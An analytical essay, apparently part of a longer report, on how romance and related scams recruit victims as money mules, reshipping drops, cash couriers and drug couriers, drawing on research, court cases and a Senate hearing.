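- "Unconditional positive regard" is the psychologist Carl Rogers's term for a therapist's acceptance of a client, whatever the client says or does. A persona who adores the victim and never criticizes them offers an imitation of it.
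- "Activating norms of romantic relationships" means appealing to what partners are supposed to do for each other, such as trusting one another and helping out. It makes a question look like disloyalty. The requests about dry cleaning relied on the same norms.
- "Cognitive immersion" suggests a relationship so absorbing that the victim thinks about almost everything from inside its story, and gives little attention to facts that do not fit.
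- "Manipulating role" probably refers to casting the victim in a part that comes with duties, such as a wife or a business partner.
- "Sleep deprivation" presumably comes from conversations that go on late into the night. A tired person is worse at noticing that a story does not add up. A difference in time zones could have this effect without anyone planning it.
- "Signing is believing" plays on "seeing is believing." Putting one's name to a document probably makes the story behind it feel more real, and makes backing out feel like breaking a promise.

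Unlike the other tactics, which give victims reasons to act, sleep deprivation weakens their ability to examine the reasons they already have.

The study is valuable because the messages date from before the arrest. The woman, her family and especially her lawyers had an interest in emphasizing how skillfully the scammers had manipulated her, but they could not change the chat logs. But finding a technique in a conversation does not show that it worked. Scammers probably send the same flattery and midnight messages to many people who never carry anything for them. A single case cannot show which of these techniques mattered, or whether any did.

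Whitty's case also differs from Huhn's three in that the scammers had to keep a courier from finding out that there was a crime, while Huhn's victims knew about the crime and helped anyway. Cognitive immersion and exhaustion could well keep someone from finding out, but an appeal to what partners owe each other works on people who already know.

### What happens when the victim resists

When a victim has doubts, scammers commonly go back to courtship. On Huhn's account, this would mean repeating the same premises, but Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan note that research gives little detail on what scammers say at this stage.

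Some scammers pressure victims with guilt, using lines like "If you really loved me, you'd do this for me." Others threaten to end the relationship or harm themselves, and a few threaten violence.

In *Understanding Romance Fraud* (2018), Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards compared this behavior with domestic violence. They interviewed 21 Australian victims and used the concept of psychological abuse to explain how scammers get victims to comply with one demand after another without violence. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan draw on this study for several tactics in the crime script. Scammers ask the victim to keep the relationship secret. They overwhelm the victim with affection, leaving little time or space to think about money. They also abruptly stop writing, which makes the victim anxious.

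These tactics reinforce each other. Secrecy cuts the victim off from friends who might offer comfort or a second opinion, so the scammer becomes the main source of both. The scammer's silence then hurts much more. If the scammer starts writing again once the victim has done as asked, the victim learns that obedience brings relief. AlphaGalileo reports similar behavior by Camilla, who punished Roger with delayed replies and emotional distance. It also describes a "shame cycle," in which victims blame themselves and go on paying.

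This mechanism differs from Huhn's because a victim can agree to a transfer to end three days of silence without changing their beliefs about the money or the partner.

Carter also compares romance fraud with coercive control, a pattern of behavior by which one partner dominates the other's life. The Serious Crime Act 2015 made coercive control an offense in England and Wales. She finds that romance fraudsters and coercive partners both isolate people, demand secrecy, encourage self-blame and distort the victim's sense of reality. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan add that some scammers expect the victim to be constantly available and to account for time spent away from the conversation.

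The comparison has limits. A violent husband can take the car keys or block the door, while an online scammer can control only someone who keeps answering, and the victim can, in principle, block the number. Abuse may therefore explain why attached victims find it so hard to leave, but it does not explain how they became attached. Cross and colleagues also relied on victims' recollections, and people who have since learned the truth may remember as abuse what felt at the time like a lovers' quarrel. The later view may still be right, since victims of domestic abuse often recognize it only afterwards, but it is a poor guide to what they were thinking when they agreed to something.

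### When the first crime becomes a threat

Barnacle told CBS News that once a victim has moved stolen money, scammers can and do use that crime as a "hook" to force further help. He said victims tend to think, at the time of the transfer, that they are handling their lover's business proceeds. So a victim might first learn that the money was stolen when the scammer threatens them.

Such a threat can work even against someone no court would convict. The victim only has to think that the police would not believe them, and they have good reason to think so, because the account is in their name, the bank has a record of every payment, and the person who asked for the payments used a false identity. The scammer is probably abroad and risks little except losing a mule.

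Blackmail can also keep a victim moving money after they have tired of a lover who never turns up, because every transfer made under threat gives the scammer more to reveal. Even a victim who understands this may find another transfer less frightening than confessing.

Kowal's daughter, Gowe, thinks something like this happened to her mother. She believes Kowal realized she was being scammed, tried to get out, and only then became a money mule, because she felt she had no choice. If so, Kowal lost her savings because she was in love, but she laundered money because she was afraid, and repeated declarations of love had little to do with the laundering. Huhn's mules, by contrast, still believed in the relationship. But Gowe was reconstructing events from what her mother had left behind, and Kowal may still have half believed in Frank Borg even after she became afraid of him.

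No one knows how often scammers use this kind of blackmail. Barnacle gave no figure. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan cite one study for blackmail over money laundering and only Whitty's case for blackmail over drug smuggling.

### Does repetition cause compliance?

Huhn claims only that persistent contact with a scammer who repeats these premises "can" result in a decision to co-offend. Three victims are enough to show that such a decision sometimes follows such contact, but not that the repetition caused the decision. The figure of 87 percent is also weaker evidence than it appears.

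Heavy messaging may be an effect of commitment rather than its cause. People in love write a lot, and scammers have reason to spend more time on victims who write back. The three mules may have both exchanged so many texts and laundered money because they were already devoted.

The length of contact also makes the number of texts hard to interpret. Scammers generally build trust before they ask someone to launder money, so a victim who loses interest after two weeks may never be asked. Those who stay for a year have more texts and are also more likely to receive the request. The count also includes texts sent after the first transfer, and moving money takes a lot of arranging, so some of the roughly 117,000 texts may be a result of the laundering.

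The texts in Huhn's data could be divided much as they are even if repetition had no effect. Nineteen victims might drift away or become suspicious early on, while three stay because they are lonely and in love, and the scammers ask only those three to move money.

Having only three scammers makes this worse. Each presumably had a favorite story and way of telling it, so a difference between victims may really be a difference between scammers. Huhn also used grounded theory, a method in which the researcher develops an explanation from the data instead of testing a hypothesis. That was reasonable, since he could find no thorough earlier study of the subject, but the texts he used to develop the theory can't also serve as an independent test of it.

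Other research does not fill the gap. Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues (2023), in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, found 26 peer-reviewed empirical studies published between 2000 and 2021. Half were purely qualitative, and Whitty wrote or co-wrote nine of the 26. Bilz and colleagues included a wider range of work, including theses, but only one of their 44 studies is listed as an experiment. It was a before-and-after test with 12 people who had used dating sites. The UK Home Office's *Lived experiences of money muling*, which surveyed 208 people about routes into and out of muling, also notes the lack of in-depth research on the subject.

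A better comparison would start with victims who had all been asked to move money. A researcher would use only the messages sent before that request and compare victims who agreed with victims who refused, matched for length of contact and apparent attachment in the first few weeks. The researcher would count how often the scammer repeated each premise per hundred messages, because the total mostly reflects how long the two had been talking. If repetition matters, the victims who agreed should have heard the premises at a higher rate. If commitment explains everything, the rate should make little difference after allowing for early attachment.

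A sharper test would compare a victim's willingness to help with a familiar story and a new one. Suppose a scammer has talked about an inheritance for six months, then asks the victim for help collecting it and, separately, for help with an equally risky transfer based on a new story. A victim who helps out of devotion should be about as willing to do either, while one persuaded by repeated claims should be more willing to help with the inheritance. Because this compares each victim with themselves, it does not matter that some are lonelier or more trusting than others. The researcher would need many such pairs of requests, some with the new story first, and would have to judge how risky each request looked to the victim.

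Organized scams might offer something close to a randomized trial. In a group with many people typing, a supervisor may assign victims to whoever is free. Some workers will repeat themselves more than others, for reasons unrelated to the victim. If the repetitive workers' victims launder money more often, the victims' own commitment cannot easily explain the difference. Seized phones and computers could supply the messages. However, repetitive workers might also differ in other ways, such as being more diligent.

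A laboratory experiment would remove that doubt. Researchers could randomly vary how often volunteers hear a claim from a character they know to be fictional, and count how many agree to a harmless favor that depends on it. This could establish whether repetition makes people more willing to help, but not how much it adds when someone is already devoted, because nobody in the experiment would be in love.

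## Moving money and opening accounts

Scammers give romance scam victims financial tasks that range from accepting one payment into an existing account to helping find the next victim. They do not always start with the smallest task. Each task leaves a record of the helper's name but usually not the scammer's.

### From one transfer to a fake profile

The smallest task is to accept a payment. A woman in her late fifties from Omaha told KENS 5, a San Antonio television station, that her online partner would have "a friend" send money in her name for her to pick up. He then asked her to buy Amazon gift cards with it and send him the numbers. The "friend" in such cases is typically another victim, or a thief using someone else's account. Anyone who later traces the payment will find the woman who collected it. The FBI notes that the scammer may also tell a mule to keep part of the money as a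 gift, which can make it look as if she charged a fee even if she thought she was doing a favor.

Scammers then tell victims to pass the money on by wiring it abroad, withdrawing it in cash for a courier or turning it into cryptocurrency, according to CBS News. This puts another step between the stolen money and the people who stole it, though the victim may think she is paying her partner's supplier or getting his own money to a place where he can use it.

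Wire transfers, cash and cryptocurrency leave a victim with different evidence. A wire transfer identifies the next account, which investigators can examine. Cash leaves only a record of a withdrawal in the victim's name, so they may be unable to prove that they gave the money to anyone. Cryptocurrency usually leaves a record of an account at an exchange that checked the victim's identity, and of a transfer to a wallet address that they cannot connect to a person.

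The US Internal Revenue Service's *Castle Rock woman charged for conspiracy to commit money laundering* (2025) describes the indictment of Lori Kimball. A Colorado grand jury accused her of moving over $3.4 million from victims of fake online relationships into cryptocurrency accounts in her own name, and then to people overseas. These are allegations, and the announcement does not explain how Kimball became involved.

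Opening a new account takes more commitment, because the victim has to apply for it and usually has to tell the bank what it is for. The scammer posing as her partner may describe it as a separate account for a joint project, when he may only need a replacement for one that another bank has closed. An FBI notice warns that criminals may later use the account to collect money from victims of different frauds, such as tech support scams. The account holder may then find that no bank will open another account for her.

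A scammer may then ask the victim to register a company. The scammer tells her that investors want to deal with an American business, or that she and her partner will run the company together. The result is a shell company, which does no real trade but makes a large payment look like ordinary commerce. She probably gave the state her own name and address when she registered it. The Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, lists a request to register a company and open a business bank account as a warning sign, although it lists this under fake job offers.

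Some victims create dating profiles, perhaps on their own computers, that the scammer uses to lure other lonely people. This is harder to do innocently than the other tasks. A victim may believe everything she has heard about a transfer she receives, but she knows when she is inventing a person. She might still believe that her own partner is real, or be too frightened to refuse.

Denise, a 55-year-old Californian, met a man on the dating site Zoosk who said he was a construction engineer. She unknowingly helped him launder money, according to *Romance Scammer Turns Woman Into Unwitting 'Money Mule'*, from AARP, an American organization for older people. She also lost money of her own, but she told AARP that the worst part was "the illegal activity in my name."

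### Where $50,000 goes

Suppose Alan, a retired teacher, is in love with Sofia, a woman he has never met. Sofia tells him that customs officers are holding her equipment and that her agent, Carol, will pay the fee for her. On Monday Alan goes to his bank and wires $50,000 to Carol.

Carol, a bookkeeper two states away, is in love with Mark, who has told her that a client named Alan is about to settle an invoice. One group of scammers writes as both Sofia and Mark, and Carol is not one of them. Following Mark's instructions, she wires $20,000 to a supplier abroad, withdraws $12,000 in cash for a man who comes to her door, and buys $18,000 of cryptocurrency, which she sends to an address Mark gave her. By Wednesday evening the whole $50,000 is gone.

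Alan's bank sees a longtime customer come in person to send his own money to a named person at another American bank. Carol's bank sees a stranger's $50,000 arrive and leave within three days. If an employee asks about it, Carol will say it is her fiancé's business, which is false, but she believes it.

Alan sees Carol's name on his receipt, and she sees his on her statement before getting a grateful message from Mark. Alan and Carol have no reason to contact each other. The scammers, whose names are on neither account, are the only ones who see both conversations.

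Three weeks later Alan's son convinces him that Sofia does not exist. Alan reports the fraud, and the only real person he can name is Carol. As far as he can tell, she is the thief. Her bank freezes her account, which contains $9,000 of her own savings.

Alan authorized the wire himself, so Regulation E does not help him, and he bears the loss unless someone pays him back. He may be able to recover it from Carol, since the FDIC OIG warns that mules can be personally liable for repaying victims. The table excludes bank fees and anything the scammers pay to other helpers.

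| | If nobody repays Alan | If Carol hands over her savings | If Carol repays everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | −$50,000 | −$41,000 | $0 |
| Carol | $0 | −$9,000 | −$50,000 |
| Scammers | +$50,000 | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |

Each column divides the loss differently between the two victims, but the scammers keep the same amount. If Alan had reported the fraud on Monday afternoon, his bank might have recovered some of the money before Carol moved it.

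Carol would be worse off if the $50,000 had come from a hacked account, because her bank could then reverse the deposit, as in Florêncio and Herley's example. She could lose her savings and owe the bank another $41,000 before anyone decided whether she had done anything wrong.

A court can order a mule to repay much more than the mule could ever afford. In 2026 a federal judge in St. Louis ordered Sharon Dolisi, who was 79, to repay $1.97 million, according to HUD OIG, the inspector general of the US housing department. Dolisi had deposited checks from 28 victims of a lottery scam and had given debit cards for her accounts to people in Jamaica, who used them to withdraw the money. One bank closed her account less than a week after the first deposit, but she carried on for two years, lied to law enforcement officers and bank employees, and later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Her conduct makes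 her case different from Carol's, but her victims have the same problem as Alan, because Dolisi is on probation and seems unlikely to find nearly $2 million at her age.

### Laura Kowal

Laura Kowal was at first in Alan's position and later in Carol's. She was a retired hospital executive in Galena, Illinois, who had lost her husband of 24 years to cancer and joined Match.com in 2018. CBS News' *When her mother went missing* draws on hundreds of emails between her and a man calling himself Frank Borg. He claimed to be a Swedish investment adviser who, like her, was widowed and had one grown-up child and family in Iowa. Twelve days after his first email, she wrote that she loved him.

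Frank persuaded Kowal to wire money to a fake company called Goose Investments. One early payment, $75,000 of her savings, went to three people in the Chicago suburbs before she began opening accounts for him. Two of them, Anthony Ibekie and Samuel Aniukwu, later received prison sentences of 20 and 10 years. The third was Jennifer Gosha, the postal worker whose boyfriend, Ibekie, had begun by asking her to pick up his dry cleaning. Like Kowal, Gosha said a man had deceived her.

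In May 2019, seven months after they met, Kowal wrote to Frank that she was "struggling." She complained that he and the strangers he involved were learning more about her than she was about him. Frank gradually stopped writing affectionate emails and sent instructions instead. He told her to create profiles on Match.com and Christian Mingle, open several bank accounts, set up false companies and, as her savings ran down, mortgage her house.

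CBS News generally puts her losses at $1.5 million, but its later article *Romance scam "money mules" sentenced* says her financial records showed she had sent nearly $2 million. The larger figure may include other people's money that she was passing on, though CBS News does not explain the difference.

On August 7, 2020, a federal investigator left a voicemail for Kowal's daughter, Kelly Gowe, saying that Kowal might have been the victim of a fraud. According to a Missouri Highway Patrol report quoted by CBS News, at her death Kowal was also under federal investigation "for possible criminal behavior involving the creation of LLCs for money laundering." (An LLC is a common kind of small American company.) CBS News found no indication that anyone in law enforcement had warned her to stop.

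Gowe drove three hours to Galena and found the house empty. Kowal had canceled lunch with a neighbor ten minutes before they were due to leave, and the neighbor had seen her in the driveway, talking on the phone. In a filing cabinet Gowe found an undated letter addressed to her. Kowal wrote that she had been "living a double life this past year" and that it had left her "broke and broken." She said she had tried many times to stop, "but I knew I would end up dead."

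Two days after the voicemail, a couple out fishing found Kowal's body in the Mississippi River near Canton, Missouri, hundreds of miles from home. Police later found her car on a boat ramp in southern Illinois. The autopsy found that she drowned but did not establish how she got into the water. According to CBS News' *In one woman's mysterious drowning, signs of a national romance scam epidemic*, several local detectives seem to think she killed herself, though they have made no formal finding. Gowe and others close to Kowal suspect that someone involved in the fraud may have killed her.

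The emails are good evidence of what Frank told Kowal to do, and Gowe traced accounts and dating profiles that her mother had created. Why Kowal obeyed is much less certain. Gowe believes the scammers threatened her. The letter partly supports this, since Kowal evidently expected to die if she stopped, but it does not show who had threatened her or how. By then, more and more of the conversation had moved away from email, so any threats may have left no record.

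Gowe has also suggested that her mother was trying to get back the money she had lost. Kowal could have had both reasons, and her transactions would look the same in a bank's records either way.

Nobody has identified the people behind Frank. The photographs belonged to a doctor in Chile, and the emails came from Ghana. Gowe holds everyone who moved money for the scam responsible for the death of her mother, Kowal. By the end Kowal was moving money for it too, and other families may have reason to hold her responsible for similar harm.

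### Nearly $1 million in Utah

Nearly $1 million of stolen money passed through the accounts of a Utah woman described in KSL's *Scam victims can face criminal charges for helping fraudsters* (July 2026). She told KSL she had thought she was helping a man she loved start a business. Police arrested her, and she spent three nights in jail.

Her story fits the usual explanation for a new business account, but an investigator might doubt her because a million dollars is a lot for a business that has not opened yet. Someone who expects large investments, though, might take the deposits as proof that her partner was telling the truth. KSL's account comes mainly from the woman and does not include the messages that could show what her partner had told her about each payment.

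### One set of mules for two kinds of fraud

In business email compromise, criminals typically break into or imitate a company's email to trick someone, such as an accounts clerk, into paying the wrong account. The criminals need an account to receive the money, and a mule's account works for this fraud as well as for romance scams.

Olugbenga Lawal of Indianapolis, for example, laundered money for a criminal organization whose leader was in Nigeria (*United States v. Lawal*). The organization ran romance scams, often against elderly people, and business email fraud. According to the Department of Justice, the accounts that Lawal and his co-conspirators used received millions of dollars from individuals and businesses. Lawal had seven accounts, in his own name or his company's, which took in over $3.6 million in about 17 months. He moved the money to Nigeria partly by shipping cars there.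 A jury convicted him in August 2023, and a judge sentenced him to ten years and one month in prison.

*Funds left Delaware in the morning* (Lazarus, 2026) examines the trial's transcripts, testimony and exhibits much as an anthropologist might study a community. It argues that romance scams and business email fraud converged in this network because they shared accounts and a division of labor. One person could court a widow, another could deceive a company, and a third could receive the money from both. Police who file the two frauds separately may miss that the same mule handled money from both. A woman recruited through a romance scam may be laundering the proceeds of business email fraud.

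Lazarus also found that the offenders called their victims "clients" or "my partner's clients," which made fraud sound like business. The word could also help deceive a mule. When Mark tells Carol that a client is paying an invoice, he is using the fraudsters' jargon, and she takes it literally.

One of the mules, Michael Hermann, pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. Nobody had courted him. He was an apprentice watch dealer in Miami, and the leader of the ring, known as Classic Baggie, was a customer who had bought a watch for $275,000. Testimony that garwarner (2024), in *Classic Baggie*, reproduced from the trial transcript shows how quickly things moved:

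- In late November 2019, the customer asked Hermann to hold $25,000 in cash and then to send parts of it to various people. Hermann thought this was odd but wanted to stay on good terms with a rich man. He received about $1,000 or $1,500 for his trouble.
- On December 13, a wire of $261,000 from a woman in Ohio reached Hermann's business account, which had held $262.14. He expected it to pay for another watch. He learned the next day that it would not.
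- By December 28, he was sending the customer a written account of where the money had gone. He kept 10 percent, or $26,100, the most he had ever made at one time, and told the court that by then he knew what was going on.

Within about a month, Hermann went from doing favors to knowingly participating. Small requests can evidently lead to large ones even when the helper is not in love, if he wants money or a rich man's approval. As a cooperating witness, Hermann had an interest in satisfying the prosecutors, but the dated messages and bank statement support the sequence.

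He also brought in his girlfriend, Rita Assane, and a friend, who both opened accounts in their own names. According to Hermann, Assane had watched him work and was excited to join, so she did not have to be deceived.

Then a bank froze one of Assane's accounts and began asking questions. Hermann demanded to know where the money came from. Classic Baggie told him that it came from older people who thought they were in love with someone online. To reassure him, he explained that the senders had gone to the bank themselves, so they would not ask for the money back, whereas money from a hacked account could get Hermann into trouble.

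Classic Baggie relied on the difference between reversible and irreversible payments that Florêncio and Herley described. A romance scam victim also keeps defending the payment as long as the romance lasts. But the bank had frozen the account, so the reassurance was less reliable than it sounded. Lazarus likewise describes the laundering arrangements in this case as sophisticated but fragile.

In his plea agreement, Hermann accepted responsibility, together with his co-conspirators, for repaying $3,761,066, which is 144 times his first commission. He also shared in later commissions, but the debt was far more than anything he described earning.

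Other prosecutions show the same mixture. Ibekie and Aniukwu, whose group received Kowal's $75,000, ran inheritance, romance and business email scams together, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chicago-Area Residents Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2024). In April 2026, Animashaun Adebo pleaded guilty in Brooklyn over business email and romance schemes that cost victims more than $50 million. Townhall's *Nigerian-Led Fraud Ring Defrauded Victims of More Than $50 Million, Feds Say* (2026) reports that his group moved money through shell companies and sometimes through "unsuspecting middlemen." All three cases involve Nigerian offenders, so they don't show how often mules are shared elsewhere, for example by the compounds that run pig butchering.

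### Helpers who do it for a living

Nadine Wade, of the Bronx, ran Royal Treasure Chest, which the IRS's *Bronx woman convicted at trial for laundering over $2 million in funds* (2023) describes as a sham women's clothing company. Wade's partners in Nigeria and South Africa posed online as Diego or Richard Francisco, using photographs of a male model. In one version of the story, he needed money to repair the oil rig he worked on. Their victims sent the money to Wade, who took her cut and passed on most of the rest. Between about 2016 and 2021, she controlled more than 18 bank accounts, which received over $2 million. In December 2023, a jury convicted her of money laundering, bank fraud and conspiracy to commit each.

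A bank would have trouble telling Wade from a deceived helper by looking at her accounts. Like Wade, Kowal set up companies. The Utah woman handled about half as much money as Wade, and her accounts may have received it much faster. The oil rig worker who deceived Wade's victims could just as well have persuaded one of them to open an account for him.

Unlike Carol, Wade worked with the people behind the Francisco persona, knew he was invented and made money every time someone believed in him. If all of Francisco's victims had discovered the truth, Wade would have lost her income, while Carol would have lost a fiancé and stopped moving money, unless fear or debt kept her going.

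Whether someone took a cut is good evidence of whether they knew they were helping a scam, but it isn't conclusive. Deceived mules sometimes keep a share because the persona insists on it as a present, and people can knowingly help for nothing. Gosha made her lack of profit part of her defense, asking CBS News why, if she was complicit, she had been left without "50 cents." She may well have been telling the truth about that, but she later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to making false statements to a federal agent. She received three years' probation, the first six months under house arrest.

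## Shipping parcels, collecting cash and carrying drugs

Some frauds need someone to be at home when a parcel arrives, drive to a house to pick up cash, or carry a suitcase through customs. A scammer on another continent cannot do these things, so other people do them. Some are in love, others think they have a job, and one driver in Ohio thought she was making a routine pickup.

### A home address and a new label

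Thieves can rarely turn a stolen card number straight into cash. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) explains that protections such as PINs make this difficult, so thieves buy valuable goods online and resell them. The buyers are often in Russia or Eastern Europe, and many retailers long ago stopped shipping consumer goods there from the United States because so many orders were fraudulent, according to Krebs on Security, the website of Brian Krebs, a co-author of the study. Thieves therefore need someone else's American address.

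Criminals call a reshipping mule a "drop." Thieves usually go to a service that manages a group of mules rather than recruiting one themselves, and they roughly split the profits with the service's operators.

Krebs had already described a mule's working day in reporting summarized by Boing Boing's *How online crooks use work from home patsies to launder goods* (2011). A typical mule handled two to four packages a day, opening each one, checking the contents, attaching the right prepaid label and taking it to the right shipping company. The operators stole the postage as well as the goods, buying the labels with stolen cards or taking them from hijacked FedEx and US Postal Service accounts.

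Hao and colleagues collected information from several websites that ran such services. One operation had shipped nearly 6,000 packages in nine months and had revenue of more than $7.3 million a year. The researchers estimated that reshipping scams as a whole brought in $1.8 billion a year.

Six thousand packages in nine months is about 22 a day. At Krebs's rate, six to eleven mules could have handled them, with each parcel bringing in roughly $900. A multimillion-dollar operation can evidently run with about a dozen people receiving parcels at home. The $1.8 billion estimate is much less certain than the figures for a single site, because it is equivalent to about 250 operations of that size and the researchers had inside information on only a few. It is also more than ten years old, and no comparable estimate seems to have replaced it, so it is a poor guide to the size of the business today.

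The mules, many of whom lived in low-income areas, earned almost nothing. Operators promised some of them a wage of up to $750 a week plus commission, and others a flat rate per package. According to the study, as quoted by IT World Canada, the choice made no difference "because drops are almost never paid." Nonpayment limits how long mules stay, since most people will stop working, or at least start asking questions, when the first payday passes without pay. If the typical mule quit after a month, the operation above would have gone through 50 to 100 people in nine months.

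A reshipping mule is better off financially than Carol, whose bank froze her savings after she passed on Alan's $50,000. When the owner of a stolen card disputes a purchase, the card company generally refunds the owner and often takes the money back from the shop. The mule has worked without pay and has probably given the scammers personal details in a job application, but has no deposit for a bank to reverse. The shop has the mule's address, though, so an investigator will start there.

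### Jobs and sweethearts

Scammers seem to do most of this recruiting through fake jobs. Hao and colleagues describe people hired for supposed "work-from-home" jobs, and the mules in Krebs's earlier reporting had answered advertisements on Craigslist. Nobody seems to have counted how many reshipping mules were recruited through romance scams instead. Hao and colleagues' study could easily have missed them, because it examined services that managed mules in bulk, and a scammer who occasionally sends a laptop to a romance victim's house doesn't need such a service.

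The woman in Kent County, Michigan, who forwarded laptops and watches to a man she had met online did the same work as a Craigslist recruit, but she had to believe that her partner was real and had an honest reason for sending expensive electronics through her house. A recruit only has to believe that the employer is real, and needs no opinion about the person writing the emails. Unpacking boxes and filling in records also looks like an ordinary job, which may reassure someone who has never met a colleague.

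A recruit who was promised wages has a reason to leave when they don't arrive. A romance victim probably stays longer, because she is doing her boyfriend a favor and doesn't expect to be paid. But job advertisements are a cheap way to find replacements, so an operator who loses mules every month may not care.

### A driver in Ohio

A reshipping mule need never meet the person whose card paid for the goods, but someone who collects cash may have to go to the victim's door. Espinoza (2024), in *The Grandparent Scam*, uses the term "human layering" for placing other people, some of them victims themselves, between the scammer and the person losing the money. She takes the word from money laundering, where layering means sending money through a series of accounts to hide its origin. Every extra person or jurisdiction makes an investigation more expensive, and she argues that a single scam can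 become so costly to pursue that most agencies will not try.

One case began with a grandparent scam, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, or an official holding one, and asks for money. In March 2024, William Brock, an 81-year-old farmer near South Charleston, Ohio, received calls demanding $12,000 in supposed bond money for a relative. According to Dayton Daily News' *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver* (2026), the scammers reportedly told him that he and his family would die unless the woman who came for the money called to confirm she had it.

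The scammer then ordered a pickup through the Uber app, according to My Columbus Magic's *Ohio Man Convicted in Fatal Uber Shooting of Black Woman*. Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, a 61-year-old driver, accepted what looked like an ordinary delivery and went to Brock's house to collect a package.

Brock thought the Uber driver was one of the criminals. The camera in her car recorded her backing away and shouting for help while he demanded her phone and threatened to shoot her in the leg. He shot her six times, and she died in surgery. Prosecutors said she was unarmed and posed no threat, according to AP's *83-year-old man convicted of killing Uber driver*. Brock claimed self-defense, but in January 2026 a jury convicted him of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping. On February 2 a judge gave him 21 years to life, a sentence fixed by law. His lawyer said he would appeal. The FBI was still investigating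 the scammers, and none had been brought to justice.

Espinoza writes that the scammer "manipulated" Hall into taking part in a courier fraud, but it can't have taken much manipulation, since nobody had to court her or invent an inheritance. She made her living by accepting jobs from strangers through an app, and this one looked like the others. Espinoza borrows a distinction between affective trust, which comes from an emotional bond, and cognitive trust, which comes from reasons to think someone reliable. Joy, Frank Borg and the other personas depend heavily on affective trust. Hall only had to believe that a job on the Uber app was real, and she trusted Uber more than the customer.

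Unlike money laundering through bank accounts, where the owners need never see each other, a pickup at someone's home can bring two deceived people face to face. Each knows only part of the story and may take the other for the criminal. Alan concluded that Carol was the thief when he found her name on his receipt. Brock reached the same conclusion about Hall when she was standing in his driveway and he had a gun.

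The case involved no romance, but a romance scammer could use a driver in the same way. Carol would have had no way of telling whether the man who came to her door for $12,000 in cash belonged to the gang, was another victim, or was a driver who thought he was picking up documents. Many cash couriers do know what they are doing, like the New Jersey defendants who allegedly used false names. Espinoza's paper gives the practice a useful name, but it draws on official records, press reports and earlier research on a single killing, so it can't show how common the practice is.

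### Operation Cocoon

The best figures on deceived drug couriers come from a February 2016 hearing of the US Senate Special Committee on Aging, *Do You Know What Is in Your Suitcase* (2016). Scott Brown, an official at Homeland Security Investigations, described Operation Cocoon, in which his agency and US Customs and Border Protection looked for travelers who might unknowingly be working for traffickers. He said the agencies had identified more than 144 people caught carrying drugs since October 2013. Of these, 83 were US citizens, 30 of whom were apparently still in prison abroad.

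In his written testimony, *International Drug Smuggling Scams Targeting Seniors*, Brown (2016) put the couriers' average age at about 59 and the oldest at 87. Agents also found a 97-year-old who was about to leave and persuaded him to stay home. Although the hearing was about fraud against the elderly, an average of 59 with some couriers in their eighties means that many were well below retirement age.

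| Operation Cocoon, to February 2016 | |
|---|---|
| Methamphetamine seized | 272 kg |
| Cocaine seized | 209 kg |
| Heroin seized | 11 kg |
| Ecstasy seized | 4 kg |
| Facilitators arrested in Spain | 9 |
| Facilitators arrested in Argentina | 3 |
| Facilitators arrested in China | 2 |
| Facilitators arrested in Hong Kong | 1 |

If all 496 kilograms came from the 144 couriers, each carried about three and a half kilograms on average. Brown told the senators that a kilogram of methamphetamine sold for about $66,000 on American streets and for well over $400,000 in Japan. Three kilograms would be worth about $1 million more in Japan than in the United States. Traffickers don't collect the full street price, but the difference is large enough to easily cover a courier's flights and hotels and the expense of sending months of affectionate messages.

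The traffickers paid for the trip and sent the courier through several countries. At one of the stops, which could last days, a supposed business partner handed over a gift or an extra suitcase with drugs hidden inside. Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, said that a courier who looked inside would probably notice nothing unusual.

Besides romance, traffickers used stories about inheritances and business opportunities, though Brown did not say how many couriers had fallen for each. Daniel Seibert, a 79-year-old from Arizona, believed that someone would help him collect money he was owed, and no romance was involved. The trip also included Dubai, where he had never been despite visiting 76 countries. A man he knew only by email and telephone told him to pick up a package in Britain and take it to Japan as a thank-you present for a banker. Agents stopped him in Atlanta. He had lost about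 $150,000 to scammers over the previous six years.

The 15 arrests amount to about one facilitator for every ten couriers. Foreign police made all the arrests outside the United States, some after joint undercover work. A Justice Department lawyer at the hearing said she did not believe anyone had yet brought her department a case to prosecute.

Brown wrote that the operation had disrupted the traffickers so much that they now used fewer elderly people and fewer Americans, and had to use younger couriers from other countries. Those younger couriers may have been deceived just as thoroughly. The evidence for the shift also came from the agency whose success it showed. Officers looked for travel patterns and ways of buying tickets that they had learned from earlier cases, so they could have missed a gang that changed its habits but still used older Americans.

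Senator Claire McCaskill referred to the 30 Americans on Brown's list, all in foreign prisons, as victims. Brown replied that he could not be certain that all of them had known nothing.

### The pastor and the real estate papers

In July 2015, security staff at Madrid airport X-rayed the carry-on bag of a retired pastor from Maine and found nearly two kilograms of cocaine. His son, Andrew Martin, told the Senate hearing how the drugs got there.

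About seven years earlier, when the pastor was 70, single and lonely, he had moved in with his daughter. In an online chat room he met Joy, who said she was a poor artist in her thirties, originally from Nigeria and living in Britain. They chatted for hours almost every night. His income was $1,000 a month from Social Security, and for six years he often sent Joy money instead of paying his daughter rent.

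Joy told the pastor that her rich father had been murdered in Africa and had left her an estate in South America worth millions. She said that the deed was in Peru and she could not get a visa, but that if he brought her the papers, they could live comfortably together. He promised to go if she could find the fare. She said she had no money either, and put the trip on hold.

In 2015 he married a local woman and told Joy that their relationship had to end. Joy reminded him of his promise and offered him a large sum to keep it. His wife advised him not to go, but he went.

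Joy's family lawyer was supposed to meet the pastor at the airport in Lima with the papers, but nobody came. The pastor waited in a hotel until his money ran out, and Joy wired him more. After ten days a man arrived with a plane ticket to London and two sealed packages that felt like books. The man said airport security was welcome to open them, which apparently satisfied the pastor, who never looked inside. The next day the pastor flew to Madrid, the first of two stops, where security stopped him as airline staff were taking him to his connection in a wheelchair.

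He pleaded guilty, and in January 2016 a Spanish court sentenced him, at age 77, to six years in prison. His wife, who had been getting frightening calls from men looking for him, had told him she wanted a divorce.

The pastor had already told Joy that it was over before he carried the drugs, so love alone doesn't seem to explain why he did it. According to his son, he was broke, wanted to recover what he had sent her, and had given his word. Paul, the invented victim who moved money for a scammer, similarly hoped to get his $40,000 back, although Paul knew the woman was fictitious. The errand was also familiar to the pastor by then, because Joy had introduced the inheritance before she needed him to act on it. The scammers in Huhn's texts likewise kept repeating the claims on which their later requests would depend.

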